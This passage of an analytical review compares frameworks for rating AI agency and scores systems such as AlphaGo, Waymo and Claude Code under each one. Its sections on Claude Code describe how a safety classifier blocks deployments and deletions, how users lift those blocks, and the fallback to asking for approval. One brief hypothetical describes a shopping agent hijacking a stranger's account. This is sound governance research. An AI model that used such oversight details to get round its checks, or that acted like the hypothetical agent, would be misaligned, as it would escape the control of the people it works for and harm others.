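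The twelve papers are mostly technical surveys of how developers build agents, and they don't include the schemes from Chan and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues or Kapoor and colleagues. Wissuchek and Zschech took the word "agenticness" from OpenAI's white paper but not its components. Their typology therefore merges work from a largely separate literature, which helps explain why it has dimensions for perception and knowledge but none for the complexity of goals.

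Some of the scales combine different properties. On the knowledge scope scale, levels 0 and 1 differ in breadth, while levels 1 and 2 differ in access to new information. A medical system that knows only cardiology but reads new journal articles every day is as narrow as a level 0 system but draws on outside sources like a level 2 system. A poker program could model its opponents' intentions (level 3 for reasoning) without reviewing its own plans (level 2).

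Normative alignment is the strangest dimension, because it rates an ethical system as more agentic than an unscrupulous one with the same abilities. The original condition of normativity required only that a system have goals, and a fraudster's bot meets that condition. Restrictions can also raise a system's level on this dimension. Wissuchek and Zschech give Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, level 2 partly because it has a mode in which a human takes over. On most autonomy scales, handing control to a human would lower a system's level.

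### How humans and an AI rated the systems

To test the typology, Wissuchek and Zschech told OpenAI's Deep Research to find AI systems that met at least one of the four conditions and assign each a level on every dimension, giving reasons. They also told it to criticise the typology and propose a better one. It rated 43 systems and repeated the process three times, reviewing its earlier answers. Its main contribution was the normative alignment dimension. The researchers checked its references and reasoning for errors, but acknowledge that there were too many citations to verify them all.

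The paper reports no figures for agreement between the human and AI raters, and its design could not have produced meaningful ones. The researchers reviewed the AI's ratings instead of rating the 43 systems independently, so they saw its answers before forming their own. The repetitions weren't independent either, because Deep Research had already seen the earlier answers. The typology's stability over three rounds shows that Deep Research changed little of its earlier work. It doesn't show that two assessors would give a system the same level.

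*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which did measure agreement between raters, suggests why this matters. Its author and three AI models from different companies separately classified 55 papers on evaluating agents. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.83 on the fairly factual question of which agreement statistic, if any, a paper had calculated. It was only 0.55 on whether the paper had used the statistic correctly, and the raters' estimates of the rate of misuse ranged from about 61% to 84%. Deciding whether a system is "reflective" or "norm-aware" is more like the second question.

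Wissuchek and Zschech rated four further systems themselves, using hands-on tests and developers' documents from early 2025. Where companies disclosed too little, they estimated. The levels below follow the order of the dimensions in the previous table:

| System | Cognitive levels | Total | Environmental levels | Total | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | Research agent |
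| Microsoft's Copilot Agents | 2, 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 | Task agent |
| Microsoft's Copilot Chat | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | Simple agent |
| Operator | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 6 | Complex agent |

A total of 6 or more counts as high, and the combination of high and low totals determines the type. Adding up ordinal levels is unjustified for the reasons given earlier, and here it also means that changing one level can change a system's type. Copilot Agents and Operator both have exactly 6 for environmental agency. Operator gets level 2 for operation because it runs until the user stops it, but it also works in separate sessions and remembers nothing between them, which seems to fit level 1. Lowering that one level would make Operator a research agent, a type that supposedly cannot act in its environment, even though Operator fills in forms on websites.

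Deep Research's level 0 for interactivity is also debatable, because searching the web is tool use. If the rating is right, Deep Research takes no action in its environment and would fail Bent's gate, even though Aguirre saw it as a strong step toward agents.

The separate levels rank most pairs of these systems without any totals. Operator dominates Deep Research and Copilot Chat, and both Deep Research and Copilot Agents dominate Copilot Chat. The levels don't settle how Copilot Agents compare with Operator or Deep Research. Copilot Agents remember earlier sessions, unlike the other two, but handle only one-step tasks. A company choosing among the three would learn more from that difference than from the names of the types.

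## Six systems scored under each scheme

Wissuchek and Zschech rated four products on their own scales, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems on theirs, but the two sets have no system in common. To compare the schemes, this section scores the same six systems under all of them. The six are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four, a factory arm that welds car bodies along a programmed path, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it stood in late 2026. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the Levels of AGI paper, already rates AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Aguirre's essay classifies several systems of these kinds.

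### Claude Code in late 2026

Claude Code connects a Claude model to a user's files and command line. It is widely used. One Anthropic analysis drew on sessions from about 235,000 people, and Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, and searching the web. Other tools launch subagents, which work on part of a job separately, or schedule later work. The list understates what the agent can do, since a shell command can start almost any program on the computer.

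The user chooses a permission mode, which determines what Claude Code may do without asking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, only reads run without approval in Manual mode, while in auto mode everything can, subject to background safety checks. A second AI model, the classifier, performs these checks. Manual mode used to be the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch to auto mode for four subscription plans in August. In recent versions, terminal sessions on every plan normally start in auto mode.

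In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files in the project folder, install the software the project requires, and push changes to its repository. By default, a classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage, and transfers of sensitive data to outside parties. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

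Claude Code has no fixed limit on how long it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's February study, Latent Space reports. But a user can set a goal, such as getting every test to pass, and Claude Code then starts one turn after another until a separate model judges that the goal has been met or never can be. Anthropic suggests that users who want a limit write one into the goal, such as 20 turns. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also describes routines that start on a schedule or in response to an event, with nobody present, and keep recurring until the user turns them off.

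### The scores

In the table below, a dagger (†) marks a placement that a scheme's authors published for the system or its type. The others are new estimates based on the published definitions. L, M and H mean low, medium and high, and are used for schemes that don't define levels. T, I and A are Bent's threshold, intermediate and advanced levels. Claude Code is scored in auto mode with a goal set.

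| Scheme and order of dimensions | Factory robot | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: underspecification, directness, goal-directedness, planning | L, H, L, L | H, M, H, H | M, L, L, L | H, M, M, M | H, H, H, M | H, H, H, H |
| Morris and colleagues: performance, generality | 0, narrow | 4, narrow† | 1, general† | 1, general | 3 or 4, narrow | 2 or higher, general |
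| Shavit and colleagues: goals, environment, adaptability, independent execution | L, L, L, H | M, L, M, H | M, M, M, L | M, M, M, M | M, H, M, H | H, H, H, H |
| Aguirre: strong properties, risk tier | Autonomy†, RT-1 | Intelligence†, RT-1 | Generality, RT-1 | Generality, RT-1 | Autonomy† and perhaps intelligence, RT-1 or RT-2 | All three, RT-3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2, 1† | 2, 2, 3, 3† | 3, 3, 4, 3† | 4, 4, 4, 2† | 4, 3, 4, 3 |
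| Bent: environment, goals, coherence, learning, autonomy | Not an agent | T, I, T, T, I, if it qualifies | Not an agent† | I, I, T, T, I, if it qualifies | I, I, I, T, I | A, A, I, T, I |
| Wissuchek and Zschech: four cognitive levels; four environmental levels | 0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1; 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 2; 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 2; 2, 2, 2, 2 |

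The welding robot does one unvarying job, which explains most of its low levels. Its directness and independent execution are high because it acts on the metal itself and welds reliably for months without help. Morris and colleagues class calculators as narrow non-AI, and the robot's fixed program belongs in the same class. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the robot has one automated task and a small but physical effect. It fails Bent's entry requirements because it keeps no up-to-date picture of its surroundings. Under Wissuchek and Zschech's scheme, it gets credit only for using a tool and for running until someone stops it.

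AlphaGo works out for itself how to win, so it scores high on everything in Chan and colleagues' list except directness. Its moves affect nothing outside the game, even though nobody vets them. Under Shavit and colleagues' scheme, it has a single, hard goal and can handle unfamiliar positions, but nothing beyond Go. It carries nothing from one game to the next, so it meets Bent's requirement for persistent state awareness only if each move counts as an interaction. Under the last scheme, it plans, follows explicit rules and keeps track of the current position, but its knowledge is narrow and fixed.

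ChatGPT-3.5 handles vague requests on many subjects, but a person has to make the request, check the answer and act on it. Aguirre calls the later GPT-4 strong only in generality, and ChatGPT-3.5 was no stronger. ChatGPT-3.5 has the same environmental levels that Wissuchek and Zschech gave Copilot Chat, a similar product.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet can take several steps by itself when given tools. It gets middling levels because of doubts about its reliability, since even OpenAI's newer computer-use model of March 2025 failed most tasks on OSWorld. The same doubts keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet below Aguirre's standard for strong autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that AI systems of around 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI" under Morris and colleagues' scheme. Bent leaves open whether language models with tools count as agentic, and one that forgets everything when a session ends is a borderline case.

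Morris and colleagues expect that cars with full, SAE Level 5 automation would "likely" rate as Exceptional or Superhuman narrow systems. A Waymo car gets a slightly lower estimate because it drives only under set conditions. Given a destination, it works out a route and acts directly on a complicated environment, but it does one kind of job and sometimes needs help from remote staff. Most of its trips involve less long-range planning than a game of Go.

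Claude Code's high levels come from its tools, its goals and how long it works unattended. A.4 fits because Claude Code does everything alone until the classifier repeatedly rejects its actions. E.3 assumes that the default blocks keep most of its effects local. It also counts acting on live computer systems as physical action, because that is the nearest category without a human in between. G.3 is a cautious score, but raising it to G.4 would not change which of the other five systems Claude Code dominates in auto mode. Its level in Morris and colleagues' grid is only "2 or higher" because the benchmark needed to set an exact level doesn't exist. Claude Code passes Bent's gate because it restores an unfinished goal when the user resumes a session. Learning is its weak point, since new models come from Anthropic in batches. Under the last scheme, it earns level 2 for interactivity by writing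 and running its own scripts.

### How many pairs dominance ranks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published levels show how much a ranking depends on which dimensions a scheme includes. For each pair of systems, the table names the higher one if its profile dominates the other's.

| Pair | All four dimensions | Without generality | Without autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 | Not ranked | Not ranked | ChatGPT-3.5 |
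| AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude | Claude | Claude |
| AlphaGo and Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude | Claude | Claude |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo | Not ranked | Waymo | Not ranked |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo | Not ranked | Waymo | Not ranked |
| **Pairs ranked** | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

Generality is the only dimension on which the Waymo car scores below either language model. Without it, the car ranks above Claude, tying on goal complexity and leading on autonomy and efficacy. Autonomy is AlphaGo's only advantage over ChatGPT-3.5, so dropping it ranks ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo. That ranking depends on ChatGPT-3.5's published goal complexity score of GC.3, which looks generous. At GC.1, it would score below AlphaGo on that dimension, and the pair would be unranked again. Dropping efficacy or goal complexity instead would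 leave the same three pairs ranked.

To rank the other pairs without dropping anything, an assessor needs weights. Suppose that all steps on one dimension are the same size, which is more than an ordinal scale promises, and let *w* be the value of a step. The Waymo car is one step ahead of Claude on autonomy and on efficacy, and one step behind on generality. Claude therefore ranks higher only if

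*w*(generality) > *w*(autonomy) + *w*(efficacy).

Someone studying which jobs AI could take over might accept that, but a road safety regulator would not. AlphaGo would outrank ChatGPT-3.5 only if one step of autonomy were worth more than one step of efficacy, one step of goal complexity and two steps of generality combined. It's hard to think of a purpose that would justify that weighting.

Adding the robot and Claude Code makes 15 pairs, and dominance ranks nine of them. Claude Code ranks above every system except the Waymo car. The robot ranks below the car and both Claude systems, but not below AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5, because welding metal scores higher than playing a game or giving advice.

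Two of these results depend on doubtful levels. If Claude Code's efficacy were scored E.4, it would outrank the driverless car, tying with it on three dimensions and beating it on generality. If its autonomy were scored A.3 because it still needs the user's approval to deploy to production, its profile would be identical to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about two years older.

### The robot, AlphaGo and the chatbot under different schemes

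The schemes differ most on the factory robot. Chan and colleagues say such robots have no agency, and they have none on Dung's account either. Aguirre counts robots as strongly autonomous, which puts this one in the same tier as AlphaGo. Bent's scheme excludes it, although Bent's example of the lowest level of environmental interaction is an arm that picks up parts from set places.

The robot could score A.0, A.1 or A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. It fits A.0 because an engineer dictates its every movement, A.1 because it automates a single task, and A.4 because it does its whole job alone under set conditions. This ambiguity supports Chan and colleagues' decision to leave autonomy out of their list.

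AlphaGo has the highest published performance level of the six, three levels above ChatGPT in the same grid. But on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, AlphaGo has the lowest efficacy of the six and ties with the robot for the lowest generality.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates AlphaGo on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published levels, but the order is reversed on the estimates for Chan and colleagues' characteristics. AlphaGo scores well on those characteristics because it pursues a numerical objective through a long chain of dependent decisions, and they don't include Claude's breadth. The reversal depends on counting a game as at least partly "the world". If AlphaGo's directness were low instead of medium, neither system would dominate the other. AlphaGo would still rank above ChatGPT-3.5, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme leaves those two unranked relative to each other.

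ChatGPT-3.5 does best under schemes that measure breadth. Morris and colleagues classify it as general, and its G.3 rating matches that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does worst under schemes that measure what a system does by itself, because its directness and independent execution are low and it has no tools. Bent's gate excludes it. It can still have large effects through people who take its advice, but only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale explicitly credits it for this.

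### Claude Code with every action needing approval

Suppose a user requires Claude Code to get approval for every action. Manual mode comes close, although it allows reads without approval. The model, the tools and the goal stay the same, but an overnight run would stop at the first action and wait until morning. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Scheme | Auto mode | Approval for every action | Does the score change? |
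|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | H, H, H, H | H, L, H, H | Yes, on directness |
| Morris and colleagues, performance and generality | 2 or higher, general | The same | No |
| Morris and colleagues, way of working | 4, AI as an expert | 3, AI as a collaborator | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues | H, H, H, H | H, H, H, L | Yes, on independent execution |
| Aguirre | All three, RT-3 | The same | No |
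| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | Yes, on autonomy and efficacy |
| Bent | A, A, I, T, I | A, A, I, T, T | Yes, on autonomy |
| Wissuchek and Zschech | Totals 7 and 8, complex agent | Totals 7 and 7, complex agent | One level changes, but not the type |

The effect of requiring human approval is clearest under Chan and colleagues' scheme, because they define directness as acting without a human in the loop. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, whether efficacy drops depends on why the assessor chose E.3. If Claude Code was scored as having limited effects but acting directly, approval makes it mediated and lowers it to E.2. An assessor who had already treated it as mediated, with intermediate impact, would leave it at E.3.

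When Claude Code scores 2, 2, 4, 3, the two-year-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates it, and the number of ranked pairs among the six systems falls from nine to seven. This result fairly describes the two deployments, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a comparison of the models. It also depends on the cautious score of G.3 for Claude Code, since at G.4 neither system would dominate the other.

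Switching to Manual mode doesn't change the agent's place on Morris and colleagues' grid, which rates potential. They record the change on their separate autonomy scale. Aguirre's tier doesn't change either, because a user can easily make the agent autonomous again with a few key presses, and the prompt that asks for approval of a shell command often includes an option to switch to auto mode. A regulator who lowered the agent's tier because of the setting would be relying on every user to keep the agent in Manual mode.

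The change makes little difference under Wissuchek and Zschech's scheme. Claude Code would lose one level for working in sessions instead of continuously, but both totals would be 7, and 6 is enough to count as high. Approval could even count in its favour on normative alignment, as human takeover did for Operator. Zheng and colleagues' pair of levels suits this case best, because the capability level would stay the same while the permission level fell.

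The comparison also depends on who counts as a supervisor. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with the classifier's. For Chan and colleagues, only a human in the loop reduces directness, so the classifier doesn't reduce it. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, control can also come from another AI system. If the classifier qualifies, Claude Code is supervised in both modes, and its autonomy rises by less than the table shows.

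In Anthropic's own testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The company has an interest in that finding, but it's plausible that people who approve hundreds of commands stop reading them. If the finding holds up, several of the schemes give manual review a lower score even though it lets more dangerous commands through. The lower score correctly reflects that the agent is less independent under manual review, but a regulator would be wrong to read it as a sign of safety.

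## Which dimensions the schemes share

Requiring approval for every action lowered Claude Code's score for directness of impact under one scheme, for independent execution under another, and for autonomy under three more. Dimensions with different names can therefore measure much the same thing. Two schemes also use the same name for different things.

The two tables below match dimensions by what they measure rather than by name. A match is close if the dimension is mainly about the idea in the left-hand column. It is partial if the dimension covers only some of the idea or mixes it with others, or if the scheme assumes the idea without scoring it. These matches are judgements based on the published definitions, and some could reasonably be classified differently.

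| Idea | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Morris and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from human direction | Partial: directness of impact, underspecification | Close: autonomy | Close: autonomy | Close: independent execution |
| Pursuit of goals | Close: goal-directedness | Close: goal-directedness | Absent | Partial: assumed |
| Difficulty of goals | Partial: long-term planning | Partial: planning | Absent | Close: goal complexity |
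| No human between action and effect | Close: directness of impact | Close: efficacy | Partial: autonomy | Partial: independent execution |
| Size of effects | Absent | Partial: efficacy | Absent | Absent |
| Complexity of the environment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Close: environmental complexity |
| Planning ahead | Close: long-term planning | Close: planning | Absent | Partial: environmental complexity |
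| Memory and consistency | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Breadth of tasks | Absent | Absent | Close: generality | Partial: goal complexity, environmental complexity |
| Quality of performance | Absent | Absent | Close: performance | Partial: all four components |
| Learning | Absent | Partial: autonomy | Partial: generality | Partial: adaptability |

| Idea | Aguirre | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Wissuchek and Zschech |
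|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from human direction | Close: autonomy | Close: autonomy | Close: autonomy | Partial: operation |
| Pursuit of goals | Partial: autonomy | Partial: goal complexity | Partial: goal-directed behaviour | Partial: assumed |
| Difficulty of goals | Partial: autonomy | Close: goal complexity | Close: goal-directed behaviour | Absent |
| No human between action and effect | Partial: autonomy | Partial: efficacy | Partial: autonomy | Partial: interactivity |
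| Size of effects | Absent | Close: efficacy | Partial: entry requirement | Absent |
| Complexity of the environment | Absent | Absent | Close: environmental interaction | Partial: interactivity |
| Planning ahead | Partial: autonomy | Partial: goal complexity | Partial: goal-directed behaviour | Partial: reasoning |
| Memory and consistency | Partial: intelligence | Absent | Close: temporal coherence | Close: contextualization |
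| Breadth of tasks | Close: generality | Close: generality | Partial: goal-directed behaviour | Partial: knowledge scope |
| Quality of performance | Close: intelligence | Partial: generality | Partial: autonomy | Absent |
| Learning | Partial: generality | Absent | Close: learning and adaptation | Close: self-improvement |

### The common core

All eight schemes at least partly cover freedom from human direction. Chan and colleagues have only a partial match because they deliberately divide the idea among several characteristics. Wissuchek and Zschech's operation scale covers only one kind of direction, whether a system waits for a request. Every scheme also has at least a partial match for acting with no human in between, largely because this overlaps with freedom from direction. A person who approves each action both directs the system and stands between it and the world.

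Seven of the eight schemes involve the pursuit of goals, but only two, by Dung and by Chan and colleagues, score it directly. Shavit and colleagues assume that any agentic system can be modelled as having goals, and they count following a user's instructions as a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a system without a goal at the bottom of their complexity scale and don't count it as an agent. Aguirre treats goals as part of autonomy. The scheme by Morris and colleagues is the exception, because a system's place on their grid doesn't depend on whether it pursues goals.

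The schemes therefore share a core of some freedom from human direction and some pursuit of goals. That is not much to agree on, since a spam filter that deletes messages without asking has a little of both. *Active Inference* (2026) finds the same two ideas at the centre of the definition that AI researchers inherited from Wooldridge and Jennings, and argues that they can't serve every purpose people have for a concept of agency.

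### Testing the core on 21 other works

The eight schemes are a small sample, and several borrow from one another. Raji and Bashir (2026) provide a wider check in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. They searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library, SSRN, JSTOR and the AAAI repositories for work from 2020 to 2025 on the governance of agentic AI. They found over 3,000 papers, of which about 995 were specifically about AI governance. They removed 552 on physical devices such as vehicles and drones, and 389 on related technologies such as generative AI. Of the remaining 54, they kept the 21 that were peer-reviewed.

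They then listed which works attribute which features to agentic AI. Counting the names in their list gives these totals:

| Feature | Works, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 16 |
| Autonomy | 15 |
| Adaptability | 14 |
| Environmental interaction | 14 |
| Learning capability | 13 |
| Workflow optimisation | 9 |
| Multi-agent systems | 9 |
| Temporal coherence | 1 |

Fourteen works have both autonomy and goal complexity, and 17 have at least one of them. The other four have no listed features. Three of those are legal analyses, by Kolt, by Lior, and by Riedl and Desai, which treat an agent mainly as someone who acts for a principal. The two papers with goal complexity but not autonomy are by Chan and colleagues, which fits their decision to avoid the term "autonomy".

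The review supports the core, but it doesn't show that the core dimensions are clearly more common than the others. Autonomy appears in only one more work than adaptability and environmental interaction do, and the counts aren't exact enough for that difference to matter. Raji and Bashir inferred some features that the works don't name. Their example is a survey by Acharya and colleagues that discusses task management without mentioning workflow optimisation, but their list doesn't credit the survey with workflow optimisation.

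Raji and Bashir probably also raised the count for autonomy by using "governance of autonomous agentic AI" as one of their search phrases, which favours papers that use the word "autonomous", and by defining autonomy broadly enough to include perceiving, predicting, learning and planning. Their review is also not independent of the schemes, because the 21 works include Bent's paper and the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues.

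Other definitions mostly include autonomy and the pursuit of goals too. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) lists autonomy and goal-oriented behaviour among its five key aspects. The three dimensions in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) are independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity. According to Singapore's governance framework of January 2026, which Raji and Bashir quote, agents usually have some independence in planning and acting toward a user-defined goal.

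*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that Floridi and Sanders's 2004 definition required interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but not goals. Bent also reports that a 1999 textbook found general agreement only on the importance of autonomy. Freedom from direction therefore has a better claim to be universal than goals, the other part of the core.

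### Pursuing a goal and pursuing a hard one

Goal-directedness is how much a system acts as if it were pursuing an objective, while goal complexity is how hard its objectives are. The chess engine Stockfish scores high on goal-directedness because every move serves one measurable objective. It scores low on goal complexity, at least on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because, like AlphaGo, it has only one aim.

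An assistant that organises conferences might have the complex goal of arranging speakers, rooms and catering, but forget about the catering as soon as its user changes the subject. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* would detect this weakness because it scores how persistent a system's goals are, not how difficult they are.

Shavit and colleagues measure goal complexity partly by how hard the goal would be for a human. The chess engine does well on that measure, because beating a grandmaster is very hard, and scores lower only on the range of its goals. Chan and colleagues give the engine a top score for pursuing a single goal, but it might not count as an agent under Bent's scheme, which says that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment rather than be "fixed optimization targets".

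Goal complexity and goal-directedness are easy to confuse in the sources. Bent lists "goal complexity" as a dimension in the abstract but replaces it with "goal directed behavior" in the introduction. Lassiter and Bent later make complexity one component of goal-directed behaviour. Raji and Bashir list the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues under goal complexity, although that paper's dimension is goal-directedness, which a very simple objective can satisfy. Their count of 16 is therefore better evidence that agents need goals than that those goals must be complex.

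### Three meanings of impact

"Impact" can mean that no human stands between a system and its effects, or that the effects are large. Some schemes instead score the environment in which a system acts, and how complicated it is. Each of these systems is high on only one of the three:

| System | No human in between | Large effects | Complex environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Yes | No | No |
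| A program that reads a water gauge and tells an operator when to open a dam | No | Yes | No |
| A program that searches for mathematical proofs and gives them to a mathematician | No | No | Yes |

The thermostat clearly scores higher than the dam program on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. The two could tie at E.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, because the thermostat has a small effect on a physical environment and the dam program has a substantial effect through a person. The tie makes some sense as a rough measure of risk, but it doesn't reflect that a careful operator can catch the dam program's mistakes.

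The proof program scores highest under Bent's scheme, which explicitly includes abstract environments such as the space of mathematical theorems. If the program combines techniques in new ways to solve unfamiliar problems, it meets part of Bent's description of the advanced level, even if all it produces is a page for someone to read.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade environments, but by how much they matter to human life. On their scale, a bare room with one light switch ranks above an elaborate simulated city because the room is physical. Shavit and colleagues would rank the city higher if the system could achieve its goals there, because they grade by how many domains, parties and tools are involved. Merging the two schemes by matching the word "environment" would combine nearly opposite rankings.

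### Planning, duration and memory

The schemes account for time in three ways. Dung scores planning, as do Chan and colleagues. Shavit and colleagues count a long duration as part of a complex environment, and Bent scores temporal coherence, which depends on memory.

A chess engine is strong on planning because it compares long sequences of moves, but it doesn't need to remember anything after the game. A smart heating system may remember its owner's preferences for years without planning more than an hour ahead. A program that restarts a website whenever the site crashes can do its job for a decade without planning or remembering anything, so it has duration but lacks the other two dimensions.

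Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate dimension for any of these, but they say that memory raises goal complexity because it lets an agent carry out actions that depend on persistence. Memory doesn't always have this effect, since the heating system has a long memory but a simple goal.

Temporal coherence is the least shared of the three. Raji and Bashir list it only for Bent's paper, though they note that other authors discuss long-term memory and learning from past interactions under different headings. Bent defined it through memory and awareness of the current state, but Lassiter and Bent, following McCants, later described it as logical consistency across memory, context and intent. An assistant that remembers every instruction but acts on contradictory ones would score well on the memory part of Bent's definition and badly on the newer definition.

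### Breadth and skill

Aguirre and Morris et al. score both generality and performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score generality but not performance as a separate dimension. Dung and Chan et al. score neither. Shavit et al. say that both are distinct from agenticness, although their own components partly include them.

Aguirre's passive oracle, the clearest test case, would rank very high on Morris and colleagues' grid. But it would have little need to plan, and little directness of impact because its only action is to reply.

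Breadth and skill can also vary independently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, because generality is the key property and the models could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can do mathematics or write code, but not reliably, isn't yet general in a useful sense. AlphaFold, by contrast, performs at a superhuman level but only on one task.

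Shavit and colleagues emphasize success, an emphasis older than the current schemes. Bent mentions a 1993 vocabulary that lists "successful" first among the general properties of agents, meaning how far an agent accomplishes its task in a given environment.

### Learning

Only Bent's scheme and Wissuchek and Zschech's have a separate dimension for learning, which Wissuchek and Zschech call self-improvement. Morris and colleagues instead consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because developers can't prepare a system for every use. *Keep the Future Human* includes efficient learning in its description of full AGI, although learning isn't one of Aguirre's three properties.

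Adaptability is the nearest substitute for learning, but it covers whether a system can handle something new, not whether it learns from it. A spam filter that updates itself whenever its user marks a message learns, but it can't handle anything except email.

Raji and Bashir treat learning and adaptability as separate features, but 12 of the 13 works in their list that have learning also have adaptability. Either the two usually go together in agentic AI or most authors don't distinguish them carefully. Learning is much more prominent in that literature than in the eight schemes.

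### What "autonomy" means

Six schemes include a dimension that closely matches freedom from human direction, and in five of them it is named autonomy. The word has at least three meanings, so the schemes are less alike than this suggests.

One kind of autonomy is a lack of oversight, meaning that nobody directs or checks the system as it works. This is the main idea in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels. A script that posts a company's news every hour has this kind of autonomy, even if an unusual character in a headline would make it fail.

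Another shared dimension is the ability to cope without help. Bent emphasises recovering from errors and unexpected situations, and Shavit and colleagues require reliable success with little intervention. This ability is separate from freedom from oversight. For example, a driverless car on trial may complete a journey without its safety driver touching the wheel, even though the driver watches the whole time.

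The last meaning is the role a user gives the system. Morris and colleagues put watching films chosen largely by a sophisticated recommender at Level 2, "AI as a Consultant". The recommender scores high on the other two meanings because nobody checks each recommendation and it rarely needs help. Its role is still modest because it acts only when someone wants something to watch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also names its levels after roles, but the roles are the user's.

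Philosophers similarly distinguish between freedom from constraint and the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, a distinction Kasirzadeh and Gabriel trace to Isaiah Berlin. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, which includes elements of both. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as dependent on self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the deployment context, a division close to the three meanings above. Its experiments on how people assign causes vary only self-directedness, which it describes as freedom from outside control and the ability to generate one's own goals and means. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people judge a system that is more self-sufficient but no more self-directed.

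In practice, the two meanings often go together. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car has to avoid accidents in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult anyone. It needs to be able to cope because nobody can oversee it at that moment. But the careless shopping agent works unsupervised and copes badly.

Writers also change a component's meaning without comment. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists Shavit and colleagues' four components but replaces "independent execution" with "autonomy". Independent execution required a system to achieve its goals reliably, and a reader who takes autonomy to mean a lack of oversight would miss that requirement.

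Permission to act for someone is also a separate matter. Bent cites a proposal by Whitt to separate "agenticity", which uses Shavit and colleagues' definition, from "agentiality", the degree to which a user has authorised the system to represent them. A shopping agent that hijacks a stranger's account might work unsupervised and recover from every error, yet have no authority to act for the account's owner.

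Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in another sense, to mean relying on one's own learning instead of the designer's knowledge, and Raji and Bashir find that many authors draw on this sense. By that standard, a welding arm that runs unsupervised for months has no autonomy, because it relies entirely on its designer's knowledge.

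## Why the schemes differ

The schemes may differ because the groups that wrote them had different purposes, scored different things, or drew on different academic fields. Each explanation leads to a prediction. If purpose decides the dimensions, for example, two schemes written for the same purpose should have much the same ones. A few pairs of schemes are similar enough to test such predictions. There are too few pairs, and the schemes borrow from one another too often, to show how much each factor matters, but one good counterexample is enough to show that a factor doesn't decide the dimensions alone.

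### Purpose

Some of the schemes' choices follow from their purposes. Morris and colleagues wanted to track progress toward AGI, so they needed to measure how well systems perform. Aguirre wanted a limit that companies may not exceed, so one threshold on each property was enough. Bent wanted research on agents to be comparable, so he had good reason to record how an agent remembers things even if its memory harms nobody.

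Purpose explains the disagreement over generality less well. Shavit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel both wrote to help people govern agents, but only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality a dimension. Shavit and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues for the idea that generality can enable a system to act as an agent, which makes generality a cause of agenticness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the same work as a starting point for measuring generality as a part of agenticness.

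The schemes' purposes could still explain their differences if described more precisely. OpenAI's white paper is about who is responsible for a harm, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to match oversight to risk before harm occurs. A regulator doing that needs to know an agent's generality, partly because it affects how many kinds of job the agent might displace. Someone deciding who should pay for an unwanted plane ticket to Japan that an assistant bought doesn't need to know what else the assistant can do.

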